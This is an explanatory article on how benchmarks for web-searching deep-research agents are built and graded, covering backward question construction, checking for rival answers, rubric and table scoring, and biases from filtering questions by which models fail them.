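# Evaluating deep-research agents on search tasks with many constraints: building the tasks, grading the answers and comparing agents with people

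## What deep-research agents do and what a test of them must measure

A deep-research agent answers a request by searching the web over many steps, reading the pages it finds and writing an answer with sources. A large language model, a program trained on text, decides what to search for next and what to write. Google launched a commercial deep-research agent in late 2024 and OpenAI followed in February 2025, according to *Characterizing Deep Research* (Java, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025). People use such agents for tasks ranging from surveying scientific papers to finding one obscure fact.

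An agent may open dozens of pages before it replies, and the user sees few of them. Researchers therefore test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a procedure for scoring the answers. Many of these tasks set several conditions, because an answer that looks right often fails one of them.

### From request to answer

*AssistantBench* (2024), by Yoran, Amouyal and colleagues, is a benchmark built largely from searches that people had recently needed to do. One task is to find which Daniel Craig film has the highest rating on IMDb, the film database, among those that run under 150 minutes and are on Netflix in the United States. An agent might begin by planning to list the actor's films, drop the long ones, find out which of the rest Netflix carries, and compare ratings. It sends a query to a search engine and gets back a ranked list of titles, addresses and short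 excerpts. It then opens one of the pages and reads it. If the page gives running times but nothing about streaming, the agent revises its plan and searches for the American Netflix catalogue. When it judges that it has enough evidence, it stops and names a film.

Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, reduce this loop to three actions (search, fetch a page and stop). At step $t$ the agent chooses one based on its history, $h_t = (q, o_{1:t}, a_{1:t-1})$, where $q$ is the request, $o_{1:t}$ is its observations so far and $a_{1:t-1}$ is its past actions. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) gives a fuller version with five actions (plan, search, read, analyse and synthesise), each of which updates a stored "research state" of plans, evidence and notes. The products differ in speed and citation style, but *AI for Auto-Research*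 (2026) describes them as converging on the same cycle.

Each step builds on the earlier ones, so errors carry forward. If an agent misreads a film's running time and discards the film, comparing ratings later will not bring it back. Knowing when to stop is also hard, because no web page shows that the search is complete. Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSearchQA*, describe this as the difficulty of telling "I have not found it yet" apart from "It does not exist".

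### The parts of a test

Each condition in the film request (the actor, the length, the streaming service, the top rating) is a constraint, and a task whose answer must satisfy several constraints is a multi-constraint task. The gold answer is the one that a benchmark's authors have verified as correct. Yoran and colleagues stored a gold answer for every task, along with the web addresses that support it and an explanation of how to reach it. Gold answers can become outdated, for example when Netflix changes its catalogue, so the researchers added a date to requests whose answers would otherwise have changed over time.

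Some requests have no single right answer, so test designers write criteria for them instead. A criterion is one requirement that a grader judges pass or fail, such as "the report states the running time of each film it recommends". A rubric is the full set of criteria for one task, with any weights and rules for combining them. However, *LifeSearch* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of everyday and professional requests, uses "rubric" for a single requirement, so most other researchers would call its 4,014 rubrics over 203 tasks 4,014 criteria.

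The harness is the software around the model during a test: its search tool, page reader, step limit and prompts. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the harness from the infrastructure that runs and grades the tasks, and says that a test of "an agent" is always a test of model and harness together. Changing only the harness can have a large effect on the score. In *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) ran the model GLM-4.5 on 100 questions from BrowseComp, OpenAI's benchmark of hard-to-find facts. Accuracy rose from 19 to 27 percent when the harness made the same model keep searching after its first answer.

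A trajectory is the record of an agent's searches, page visits and reasoning on one task. Testers keep it because, as Yu and colleagues argue, an agent can reach a correct answer without valid reasoning, and it is hard to tell from a wrong answer where the agent made its mistake. For example, an agent could name the right Daniel Craig film just because the film is famous, and testers could not detect this from the answer alone.

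### Short answers, lists and reports

Benchmarks differ most visibly in the form of output they require, which largely determines how that output can be graded. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) pairs single facts with exact matching, tables with counts of correct and missing items, and reports with subjective judgement.

A short answer is a name, a date or a number, and a computer can grade it with little effort. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, a benchmark for general AI assistants, compare each response with the gold answer by near-exact text matching. They prompt the assistant to leave out units, articles and thousands separators so that a correct answer is not marked wrong for its formatting. Other researchers match answers with a language model, which tolerates more variation in wording. Grading only a short answer gives no detail about how an agent failed,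 because an agent that met every constraint but one scores zero, as does an agent that never searched.

Lists and tables carry more information than single answers. In one DeepSearchQA task, someone moving house wants cities with an average house price below £200,000, narrowed first to the five English ones with the most green space, then to the top three of those by employment, and finally to those without a clean air zone. The grader for such tasks compares the agent's set of answers $S$ with the gold set $G$ of correct answers. Precision, $P = |S \cap G|/|S|$, is the share of returned items that are right. Recall, $R = |S \cap G|/|G|$, is the share of right items that the agent returned. The F1 score combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$. If the gold set has ten entries and an agent returns eight, six of them right, then precision is 0.75, recall is 0.60 and F1 is about 0.67. Listing every plausible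 city lowers precision, so an agent cannot do well that way.

The gold list is the hard part because it must be complete, or the grader will mark correct items as errors. The grader must also recognise when two names refer to the same entity. Large tables are also hard to fill without any errors. One WideSearch task requires every Taylor Swift concert from January 2010 to May 2025, and its gold table has 533 rows and five columns, or 2,665 cells. If an agent filled each cell correctly with probability 0.999, independently of the others, it would get the whole table right only about 7 percent of the time. So it is not surprising that in 2025 the best system completed just 5.1 percent of WideSearch tasks without error, while F1 for individual items could approach 80 percent after enough retries. Reporting only one of these figures would give a misleading idea of the agent.

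Reports come closest to what the commercial products deliver, and they are the hardest to grade. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Simple QA to Deep Research* that there is more than one good report for a request and more than one way to produce it, so comparison with a single gold text would penalise valid alternatives. Graders use rubrics instead. *DRACO* (2026), which draws its tasks from requests to Perplexity's research product, applies about 39 criteria to each report, roughly half of which check facts. Unlike a single verdict, a rubric shows which parts of a request the agent neglected. But someone must decide which criteria to include, and Anthropic warns that experts may disagree on whether a synthesis is comprehensive.

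Java and colleagues avoid part of this problem by separating the research from the writing of the report. They score only the claims that the agent found, arranged as a nested list, on precision and recall. This makes the grading far more objective, but it also means that an agent loses no marks for a badly organised report. That is acceptable in a test of research, but less so in a test of what the user receives.

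### Why checking can be cheap when finding is not

A Korean question in *K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a song that is the fourth track on an album released in 2025. The song's title has five characters, not counting spaces, and its lyrics contain the Korean word for "it's okay" seven times. Finding the song from these clues means searching among all the albums released that year, while checking the gold answer, "Convenience Store Girl", takes only one track list and one page of lyrics.

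Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, compares such questions to Sudoku, where a player tries many candidates against the constraints but can quickly confirm a finished grid. An agent must search a large space in which each clue alone fits many things, but checking an answer only requires testing one candidate against a short list of conditions.

Zeng and colleagues had three models search for answers and, separately, check proposed answers, then compared the average number of search-tool calls for each task. BrowseComp-ZH is a Chinese counterpart of BrowseComp.

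| Benchmark | GLM-4.5, search | GLM-4.5, check | Qwen3-2507, search | Qwen3-2507, check | K2, search | K2, check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 75.3 | 18.0 | 32.4 | 11.3 | 27.8 | 11.2 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 48.3 | 9.0 | 18.8 | 9.7 | 38.2 | 6.3 |
| GAIA | 17.4 | 10.6 | 9.7 | 7.9 | 6.2 | 5.8 |

On BrowseComp, checking an answer took GLM-4.5 about a quarter as much work as searching for one. The gap between checking an answer and finding a correct one is probably wider, because the search figures count every attempt and most of GLM-4.5's single attempts ended in a wrong answer. On GAIA, whose questions need less searching, the gap nearly disappears for K2. Checking is therefore not much easier than searching on every web search task. Checking also improved accuracy more than extra searching did. A majority vote over eight attempts gave GLM-4.5 an accuracy of 35.7 percent. Adding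 about 100 calls for checking raised this to 45 percent, while adding about 560 calls for more searching raised it only to 40.8 percent.

Some constraints are hard to check. For the Daniel Craig request, anyone can confirm a film's length and its presence on Netflix in two lookups, but confirming that it has the highest rating means comparing it with all the other eligible films, which repeats much of the search. Wei suggests doing the research once in advance and keeping an answer key. Graders can then use the key for any number of agents without repeating the research.

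Benchmark designers also want such tasks because a grader with an answer key does not have to be as capable as the agent it grades. Mialon and colleagues argue that using language models to grade open-ended work, by contrast, requires a grader stronger than the system under test, and that there may be none for the newest systems. They compare their own questions to "proof of work" in computing, where a machine must solve a laborious problem whose solution is easy to verify. The reverse can be true of reports, since fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it, as Wei notes. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) makes answers that change with time somewhat easier to grade by fixing in advance the conditions that any good answer must meet.

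### What designers give up for easy checking

Tasks chosen because they are easy to check may not resemble what people want from an agent. *Mind2Web 2* criticises BrowseComp on these grounds, saying that its questions deviate systematically from real user queries. Few people need to identify a song from its track number and a word count, for example. *DRACO* adds that most real research requests call for judgement and open-ended analysis. Gupta and colleagues object that single-answer tests reward an agent for finding one hard-to-find answer when many users want the complete list.

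The usual reply is that single-answer tasks give clear results. Gupta and colleagues call the format a valuable scaffold because it made grading easy and objective and isolated basic skills such as navigation and search strategy. *Mind2Web 2* also grants that these benchmarks provide useful evidence about parts of the job. Realism and easy grading are also more compatible than the argument suggests, since the film request and the house-moving request have both. Report benchmarks also choose tasks that can be checked. *DRACO* kept only requests for which several experts would agree on what makes a good answer.

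An exact match shows whether an answer is right but leaves uncertain what skill produced it. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that one model, without any search tools, still answered 44.5 percent of BrowseComp questions correctly at least once in four tries. On 335 new questions that depended on facts less than 90 days old, no agent got above 2 percent without tools, and scores with search were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp. Human searchers needed comparable effort on both sets, so the lower scores are unlikely to be due to harder questions.

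Results on one set of checkable questions may also not carry over to another. Lee and colleagues cite nearly equal BrowseComp scores for GPT-5.5 (84.4 percent) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro (83.4 percent), but on their Korean questions the same models scored 45.67 and 30.00 percent. Their harness allowed ten searches per question, so language and local knowledge may not account for all of the change.

### How the benchmarks developed

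The first tests of these agents required short answers. In November 2023 Mialon and colleagues published GAIA, a set of 466 questions on which people scored 92 percent and GPT-4 with plugins scored 15 percent. AssistantBench followed in 2024 with 214 time-consuming tasks. No system scored above about 26 percent, and a model answering from memory beat the web agents of the day. BrowseComp, in 2025, aimed for harder questions. *LakeQA* (2026) reports that BrowseComp's annotators wrote its 1,266 questions by working backwards from a known fact. Later in 2025 *Mind2Web 2* and WideSearch required long lists and tables, while other groups began to grade full reports against rubrics. By October 2026 the best agent in LifeSearch, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 63.4 percent on the weighted criteria for reports on everyday and professional questions.

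## Writing hard questions that have one verified answer

The usual way to write a question that is hard to answer but easy to check is to start with the answer, a method researchers call backward, reverse or inverted construction. The writer picks an obscure fact, collects conditions that only that fact satisfies in full, and replaces any names that would give it away with descriptions. The writer then tries a few obvious searches and makes the question harder if one of them turns up the answer. The hardest parts are making sure that nothing else fits the conditions and deciding which people or systems must fail a question before it counts as hard.

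### From a fact to a question

Later benchmarks have followed the method of OpenAI's BrowseComp. According to *LakeQA*, BrowseComp's question writers added qualifiers until the chosen fact was the only solution. They then had to confirm that up to five simple search-engine queries did not reveal the answer, and that leading models, such as GPT-4 and OpenAI's own deep-research agent, failed on the question. If another person could find the answer within ten minutes, the writer added more criteria. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) point out in *BrowseComp-Plus* that OpenAI published the questions and answers but not the addresses of the supporting pages. Anyone who wants to check an answer therefore has to find the evidence again.

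*LiveBrowseComp* shows one question at each stage of writing. The writer received a film-database entry for *Where do I go from Here?*, an eight-minute documentary drama from March 2026. The writer researched the film and found that one of its two production companies is named after zero-based budgeting, a financial planning method from the 1970s. The finished question describes that company through the budgeting method and the other as having a five-letter name that suggests independent film or music, without naming either company or the film. It adds that the film deals with diaspora and the search for home, and that the same person directed it and played the lead. The writer also recorded every page visited so that a checker could retrace the path from the clues to the title.

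Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Bathys*, turn the idea of jointly sufficient clues into an explicit rule, which they use to make training questions for search agents. Their example asks for the release year of a film with three actors in it: one who played Ivan Locke in *Locke*, one who played Winston Churchill in *Darkest Hour*, and one who played Charlie Croker in the 1969 film *The Italian Job*. A solver first has to work out that these are Tom Hardy, Gary Oldman and Michael Caine. Let $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$ be the sets of films in which each appeared. Any two of the sets share several films from different years, but only *The Dark Knight Rises* is in all three, so the answer is 2012. For a question with $M$ clues, a target $t$ and a function $f$ that gives the requested detail (here the year), the rule is

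$$|f(C_i \cap C_j)| \ge 2 \ \text{ for every pair } i<j, \qquad C_1 \cap C_2 \cap \dots \cap C_M = \{t\}.$$

Under the first condition, an agent that has used only two of the clues still has at least two possible answers, so it cannot safely stop there. The second condition ensures that all the clues together are enough to identify the answer.

Next, the system makes the question vaguer in two rounds. It first replaces specific names with broader descriptions, then makes the remaining details less precise, for example by turning an exact date into a range. Both rounds make the search harder, but the second also makes each clue fit more things. If the clues become too vague, the question will have several right answers.

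The last step is to check that a simple search doesn't reveal the answer. Zhou, Leon and colleagues (2025) tested every Chinese question in *BrowseComp-ZH* on Baidu, Bing and Google, with three different sets of keywords on each. If the answer appeared on the first page of results from any of them, the writer revised the question or added a constraint. *LiveBrowseComp* was stricter, requiring that the answer not appear in the first three pages of results, but only for searches on the question's own text or a trivial rewording of it. These tests rule out only the searches that somebody tried, and search rankings change.

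### Writing and checking K-BrowseComp

Lee and colleagues describe in unusual detail how the questions for K-BrowseComp were written. Seventeen Korean-speaking writers, including some of the paper's authors, produced its 300 human-written questions. Each question had to involve specifically Korean information and rely on public web text that a reader could open without logging in or downloading a file, and its answer had to be stable over time. The writers could not use language models to draft or revise questions, though they were encouraged to test drafts on models with web access. The answer also could not be the title of a standalone page, such as an encyclopaedia entry, because an agent might find that page without following the clues.

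Every question needed at least four reasoning steps or four independent constraints, depending on its format. In the 140 parallel-branching questions, the solver tests several constraints against the same set of candidates. For example, the question about the song "Convenience Store Girl" has four clues (track number, year, title length and lyrics), which a solver can check in any order.

In the 160 multi-hop questions, each search depends on what the previous one found. One begins with question 29 of the Korean-language paper in a mock university entrance exam from June 2018. The solver finds out which poem that question discusses and uses it to identify the poet, Lee Su-ik. The solver then identifies Lee's tenth collection and finds its table of contents. The answer is the thirteenth poem listed there, "Flowers Rising Upward".

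A multi-hop question has one answer if every step has one result, so a checker can test each step for ambiguity. In the poetry question, for example, a checker would ask whether a volume of selected poems counts towards the ten. A parallel question has to be checked as a whole, because clues that each fit thousands of things can together leave one answer, and clues that look very specific can still leave two.

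Each question's writer also submitted the answer, the expected steps, their sources and a checklist of intermediate values, such as the name of the poetry collection. Lee and colleagues then checked by hand that public pages supported all of these, and returned questions with missing or inconsistent evidence. When a tested model gave a definite answer that differed from the gold answer, they checked whether that answer also fitted the question. They kept a question only when its wording, answer, steps, sources and checklist agreed.

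Writing a question backwards from the answer is quick because the writer never has to search for the answer. Lee and colleagues estimate that 10 to 15 questions take four hours to write, for which the paid contributors received the equivalent of about $60 to $70. That is 16 to 24 minutes per question, while a solver may need half an hour or more.

### How many constraints are enough

A simple calculation shows why four constraints may not be enough. Suppose that there are $N$ candidates besides the right answer, and that each of $k$ constraints fits a fraction $p$ of them, independently of the others. The average number of candidates that match every constraint by accident, and the chance that at least one does, are

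$$\lambda = N p^k, \qquad P = 1-(1-p^k)^N \approx 1-e^{-\lambda}.$$

With 10,000 candidates and constraints that each fit 10 percent of them, the results are as follows.

| Constraints | Accidental matches, on average | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 1 | 63% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 6 | 0.01 | 1% |

At these rates, a question with four constraints is more likely than not to have a second right answer. With five constraints, about 29 questions in a benchmark of 300 would still have a second right answer. A larger pool needs more constraints. With a million candidates, it takes eight to bring the chance of a second right answer down to 1 percent.

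Real constraints vary far more than this. In the song question, the lyrics clue probably removes nearly all the candidates by itself, since few songs repeat one word exactly seven times. It is also a good clue because ordinary search engines cannot look up songs by word count. The best constraints for this purpose are highly selective but hard to search for.

By the same calculation, vaguer constraints make rival answers much more likely. If a writer loosens five constraints so that each fits 20 percent of the candidates instead of 10, the average number of accidental matches rises by a factor of $2^5 = 32$, from 0.1 to 3.2. The chance of at least one rival rises from 10 percent to 96 percent.

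Constraints that tend to go together are worse still, because the later ones remove few of the candidates that the earlier ones left. The average number of accidental matches is the number of candidates times the share that fits the first constraint, times the share of those that fits the second, and so on. If two constraints each fit 10 percent, but each of the other three fits half of whatever remains, the average is $10{,}000 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.5^3 = 12.5$ accidental matches. That is 125 times as many as with five independent constraints that each fit 10 percent.

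The clues in one BrowseComp question fit at least two people. The question asks for an actor born between 1950 and 1960 whose father was born between 1920 and 1930 and married between 1940 and 1950. The actor went to a school founded in the 1940s, married between 1975 and 1985, and had two children as of 2023. The gold answer is the Indian actor Rishi Kapoor. While grading answers for *Bathys*, Chen and colleagues found that the American actor Matthew Modine also fits, since he attended the Stella Adler Studio of Acting, founded in 1949, and the question does not exclude drama schools. Most of the dates describe an ordinary family of the period, so anyone who satisfies one of these clues has a good chance of satisfying the others. Many men born in the 1920s married in the 1940s and had children in the 1950s, and those children often married around 1980.

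Dependence between constraints can also help the writer. Few actors born in the 1950s first married in the 2010s, so those two clues together exclude more people than they would if they were independent.

### Looking for rival answers

A writer rarely knows how many candidates there are or what share of them each clue fits, so the calculation cannot show that a particular question has only one answer. Researchers have to look directly for other answers that fit. They can start with agents' wrong answers, which tend to fit some of the clues. *FineVerify* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) split questions into separate requirements and had models check proposed answers against each one. Wrong answers from GPT-5-mini met 43 percent of the requirements, and wrong answers from Gemini 3 Flash met 81 percent. The sample was only five wrong answers per model, so the difference between the models means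 little, but both figures are far above what random candidates would score.

Zhou and colleagues used this approach on BrowseComp-ZH. They began with 480 drafts and removed 76 that another writer could solve within ten minutes using only search engines. Five AI systems, including OpenAI's deep-research product, then answered the remaining 404, and people checked whether any answer other than the gold one met all the constraints. They rejected 115 of the 404 questions (28 percent) as ambiguous, even though the question writers all had postgraduate training and had tried to make each answer unique. This left 289 questions.

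*LiveBrowseComp* took the search for rival answers further. Four models with search tools each attempted every question eight times, giving up to 32 answers per question. Three people independently checked each distinct answer against every constraint, and a fourth compared their findings. A question was dropped if any rival passed. *LiveBrowseComp* acknowledges that this cannot guarantee a unique answer. The method can find only the rivals that the models find, so it works least well on the hardest questions, where models are least likely to find anything that fits and the check is most needed.

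Ruling out a rival answer also takes evidence. *CMASS* (2026), a suite of search tasks that includes audited questions from BrowseComp-Plus, requires a sourced fact showing which constraint a plausible rival fails, rather than just the absence of a page confirming the rival. Without this rule, a checker who found no record of Modine's drama training might have dismissed him. The *Bathys* pipeline has an agent look for competing answers before it sees the gold one, so the agent is less likely to just confirm the answer it was given.

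To build BrowseComp-Plus, Chen and colleagues had the model o3 collect supporting pages for BrowseComp's questions. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours marking the passages that supported each clue. Of the original 1,266 questions, 1,005 reached the students and 830 passed. Most of the other 175 failed because the students could not gather enough evidence, which does not show that BrowseComp's answers were wrong.

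Yet when Zhao and colleagues audited 200 of the questions that had passed, they found errors in ten. One question described the author of an article as the winner of an architecture medal, but the medallist was a different person with the same name. Another asked for a video-game player's previous team when the player had been on several. The second kind of error is easy to miss in a clue-by-clue check, because the gold answer satisfies every clue. The true error rate may be higher than 5 percent, since people reviewed only the cases that the models had flagged.

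BrowseComp-Plus agents search a fixed collection of 100,195 documents instead of the live web. In *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that a collection of this size makes it easier to tell the right page from competing ones, so they tied 232 BrowseComp questions to an index of more than 25 million Wikipedia documents. A small collection may also leave out every page about a second valid answer, which makes the question seem to have only one.

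### Questions written by a model

Lee and colleagues also tested whether a model could write the questions. They collected Korean web pages related to the sources of the human-written questions and gave them one at a time to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.7. The agent had to work backwards from each page to a question, leaving out the answer, the page's address and the name that would most easily identify it. The question also had to target a kind of mistake that models had made on the human-written set. Their first attempts, with simple instructions, produced questions that were either ill-defined or solvable by leading models. Showing the agent hard human-written examples, or telling it which mistakes to target, gave better results.

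Each draft then had to pass three filters in order, and the agent could revise it over as many as four rounds.

1. **Searchability.** The agent runs several web searches. If the gold answer appears in the results, the question is too easy.
2. **Well-formedness.** A separate solver receives the question along with the full source page and must recover the gold answer.
3. **Difficulty.** GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash attempt the question with web search but without direct access to the page. The question passes only if both fail, and declining to answer counts as failing.

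Of 268 candidates, 100 (37 percent) passed, with 55 passing in the first round, 32 in the second, 10 in the third and 3 in the fourth. Of the 168 rejected candidates, most failed because a direct search brought up the answer, and at least one of the two filter models could solve 66.

The second filter guards against questions that their own source page does not answer. None of the three filters tests whether another page supports a different answer. The human-written questions had a partial safeguard, because the authors looked into any definite answer that disagreed with theirs. In the machine-written set, a model that found a valid rival answer would count as failing, which would help the question pass the third filter.

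### What happens when only failures survive

That problem affects any benchmark that keeps questions because models got them wrong. A model can be marked wrong because the question is hard or because the answer key is, and the filter treats the two alike. Suppose that 10 percent of drafts have a faulty key, and that the filter models are marked wrong on 90 percent of these and on half of the sound drafts. Among the questions that survive, the faulty share is

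$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.5} \approx 17\%.$$

If better models fail on only 20 percent of the sound drafts, the share of apparent failures that comes from faulty drafts rises to 33 percent. These rates are invented for illustration, but in general, the more capable the filter models are, the larger that share becomes.

Rechecking the questions that models fail can catch errors in the answer key. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a set of mathematics questions, each of which at least two of five models had to answer incorrectly. After the final evaluation, the original authors reviewed every question that no model had solved. Many contributors had already revised their questions, and sometimes their answers, after reading the models' replies, even when the question had met the threshold. Replies that disagree with the key can help show whether the key is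 correct, but this evidence is lost if the filter records only that they were wrong.

Keeping only questions that certain models fail also distorts comparisons between models. GPT-5.4-mini failed all 100 machine-written questions by construction, so Lee and colleagues give it no score on them. Other models may score higher or lower depending on how closely their weaknesses match those of the two filter models. A model that solves a question half the time may still fail it on a single attempt, so some questions pass the filter by chance and look easier when the same model tries again. Repeated attempts reduce this effect. The *Bathys* pipeline estimates how often an agent solves each question and accepts those solved less often than a set rate.

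The filter can also change the subject matter. Entertainment and media account for 36 percent of the human-written Korean questions but only 9 percent of the machine-written ones, while science, computing and academia rise from 7 to 33 percent. The machine-written questions are also longer, averaging 248 characters compared with 174. Some of these differences must come from the model's writing and the choice of pages. But a set built this way samples what two particular models found difficult, not what Korean users look for. In a small trial, people solved more of the machine-written questions than of the human-written ones. Lee and colleagues therefore call the set a "stress test" and report its scores separately.

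Human-written benchmarks can involve the same selection. BrowseComp's writers had to show that current models failed their questions. The K-BrowseComp guide encouraged writers to try drafts on models, but no fixed model had to fail for a question to be accepted. *LiveBrowseComp* instead had three people attempt each question and discarded it if any of them found the answer within 30 minutes. This kind of screen avoids tailoring the benchmark to the weaknesses of particular models, but it removes the questions that people solve quickly, which lowers the scores of any people whom researchers later test on the same set.

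## Building tasks that ask for lists, tables or current information

The writer of a single-answer question has to rule out every other answer. When a user wants everything that meets the constraints, the writer has to find all the matches before anyone can grade the agent. When a user wants current information, a gold answer that is right when the writer records it may be wrong a week later.

### How WideSearch's tables were made

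Wong and colleagues wrote 200 tasks for WideSearch, half in English and half in Chinese. Each task gives the agent a request and fixed column headings. In one example, a student wants the minimum grade average for civil engineering master's programmes that start in 2026 at Ivy League and Group of Eight universities. The agent has to work out which 16 American and Australian universities belong in the table, then find the requirement at each. Getting the list of universities wrong adds or removes whole rows, while getting a requirement wrong affects only one cell.

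The researchers started from real users' queries, many of them vague, and rewrote the promising ones. An annotator then compiled a full answer to each, recording the time taken, the search terms and the pages read. The researchers dropped any question that a strong model could answer completely without search tools. They also dropped questions that the annotator had answered in less than ten minutes or by reading fewer than ten pages.

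The test for memorised answers misses tables that a model has only partly memorised. Few models can recite a table of several hundred cells without a mistake, but a model that has memorised a third of the cells passes the test and still gets credit for them later.

In the last stage, a commercial agent attempted each task, and both the automatic grader and human experts scored its answer. If the two scores were less than 95 percent similar, the researchers revised the task or its gold table. This check can reveal a row missing from the gold table, but only if the agent returns that row and an expert notices that it is valid.

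The finished tables are large. Of the 200, 136 hold between 100 and 1,000 cells, and nine hold more than 5,000.

### Scoring cells, rows and whole tables

WideSearch's grader first checks that the answer is a readable table with the right columns, and gives it zero if not. It then pairs the agent's rows with the gold rows using a key, the column or group of columns that identifies each row. In the Taylor Swift task, the key is the concert date. The grader compares the paired rows cell by cell, with a different rule for each column. For example, the country must match exactly, while a language model checks whether two venue names refer to the same place. An agent that gets a date wrong loses the whole row, because that row no longer pairs with a gold row, whereas a wrong venue loses it only one cell.

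Commercial deep-research products often broke the format rule by returning a long report with several tables, so Wong and colleagues tested commercial assistants in their ordinary web-browsing mode instead.

A grader can score tables with precision, recall and F1, which combines the two, after choosing what counts as an item. WideSearch reports F1 for cells and for rows, along with the share of tables that are entirely correct. Suppose a gold table has 20 rows and five columns, and an agent returns 16 of the rows but gets the venue wrong in four of them.

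| Unit | Returned | Correct | In gold table | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell | 80 | 76 | 100 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Row | 16 | 12 | 20 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

The same answer scores 0.84 by cell, 0.67 by row and zero as a whole table. Recall is lower than precision because four rows are missing. Wong and colleagues found lower recall than precision in every subset of their results, which means the agents generally returned fewer items than the gold tables contained.

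The concert table showed that the whole-table score falls quickly as tables grow. If each of $n$ cells is independently right with probability $q$, the chance of a perfect table is $q^n$. For 100 cells at 99 percent each, that is $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$.

| Cells | Perfect table at 99% per cell | Perfect table at 99.9% per cell | Accuracy per cell needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 93.3% |
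| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99.31% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% | 99.86% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 99.93% |

Real errors are not independent. An agent that relies on one bad page may get a whole row wrong, and one that writes "USA" where the gold table has "United States" may repeat the mismatch throughout the table. When errors cluster, the same average accuracy produces more perfect tables. If a 100-cell table has 20 rows, and each row is entirely right 99 percent of the time and entirely wrong otherwise, the chance of a perfect table is $0.99^{20}$, or 82 percent.

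The 2025 results also show that errors in different cells of a table are not independent. The team of cooperating agents running OpenAI's o3 that completed 5.1 percent of the tables averaged 57.3 percent on cell F1. If each cell had an independent 57 percent chance of being right, the system would almost never have completed a table of 100 cells. Its accuracy must have varied widely between tasks, with a few tables nearly perfect and many others poor.

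An agent that fills 4,999 of 5,000 cells correctly gets the same whole-table score as one that returns nothing. That standard is reasonable for compiling a legal register but far too strict for planning a holiday, so evaluations also need cell and row scores. However, a high cell score does not mean that an agent is close to getting the whole table right. Kimi K2 approached a cell F1 of 80 percent after many retries, but it completed fewer than 20 percent of the tables even once in 128 attempts.

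Cell scores have risen since then. In August 2026, OpenRouter (2026), a service that gives developers access to many models, recorded 84.0 percent cell F1 for GPT-5.6 Sol with up to 25 search turns. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *WEB$HELL*, found that search agents built on GPT-5.6 Luna averaged about 66 percent on a random sample of 100 tasks. The two tests used different models and harnesses, so the gap can't be attributed to either difference alone. Neither figure shows how many tables were complete, and the invented agent above reached 0.84 without completing one.

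### Tables about something the agent must first identify

A WideSearch request usually makes clear whose concerts or which universities the user means. *DeepWideSearch* (Lan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) hides that information, so the agent has to solve a puzzle before it can start on the table. Its 220 tasks come from converting existing ones in two ways.

The first starts from a question with one hidden answer and adds a table. The researchers sampled 80 questions from BrowseComp-ZH and 20 from BrowseComp, and dropped those whose answers, such as dates and numbers, could not be the subject of a table. One remaining question describes a Chinese athlete who was the first in his sport to defend a major title and the first men's singles Olympic champion after a rule change. The answer is the badminton player Lin Dan. The converted task also asks for his competition record from 2010 to 2020, with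 the date, tournament, level, event, result and match details. Annotators spent about 30 minutes on each of these tasks, and the benchmark includes 85 of them.

The second method starts from a WideSearch table and hides its subject. A language model picks out the main entity in the request, such as a company or a performer, and a search agent collects facts about it from official websites. The system uses these facts to write a puzzle that has a single answer and takes at least one extra search to solve. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, merges the puzzle into the original request. Seven annotators with master's-level education then checked and corrected the results, taking about 40 minutes per task. This method produced 135 tasks without requiring the researchers to compile new gold tables, which takes the most work.

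Identifying the entities takes about four search steps on average, compared with 1.24 in WideSearch. If an agent misidentifies the subject, it may compile a flawless table about the wrong person. An agent with an 80 percent chance of identifying the subject and a 37 percent chance of then filling the table perfectly would succeed about 30 percent of the time. Lan and colleagues therefore report two additional scores. Core-entity accuracy is the share of tasks in which the agent identified the hidden subject. Column F1 covers only the key columns, so it measures whether the agent found the right rows.

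The best agent system completed 2.39 percent of the tables. More surprisingly, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the core entity 74 percent of the time without search tools, and scored 32 percent on cells. It may have worked out some of the answers from the clues, but the source questions were already public and many of the subjects are famous, so core-entity accuracy measures memory as well as search. Search tools raised this accuracy by up to 16 percentage points, but models often filled in the tables less well with the tools than without them.

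### Tables whose cells must be worked out

In *DeepWeb-Bench*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) do the opposite and tell the agent exactly what the rows and columns are. Each of their 100 tasks covers one industry and has eight questions about each of eight entities, usually companies, which gives 64 cells per task and 6,400 in all. For the Chinese electric-car market, the entities include BYD, Li Auto, XPeng and NIO, and one question is how much gross profit each company makes per vehicle.

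The agent receives the list of companies, so the difficulty lies in filling in the cells rather than in finding every company. Only one of the eight dimensions can be answered by looking up a published figure. Four require a calculation from several figures, two require a projection or a what-if estimate, and one tests how the agent deals with conflicting or missing evidence. On average, a gold answer cites 3.2 web addresses, and one that requires a calculation takes 2.8 steps. The experts who wrote the answers also labelled each source by type, from official filings down to unverified material, and noted whether independent sources agreed.

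When a company does not publish the figure, the gold answer is "not available" and the score depends on how the agent responds. A precise number scores 0, however plausible. A wide range with an explanation of the estimate scores 0.5, and "not available" with a justification scores 1. A cell left blank when the agent runs out of its 30 minutes or 200 tool calls also scores 0.

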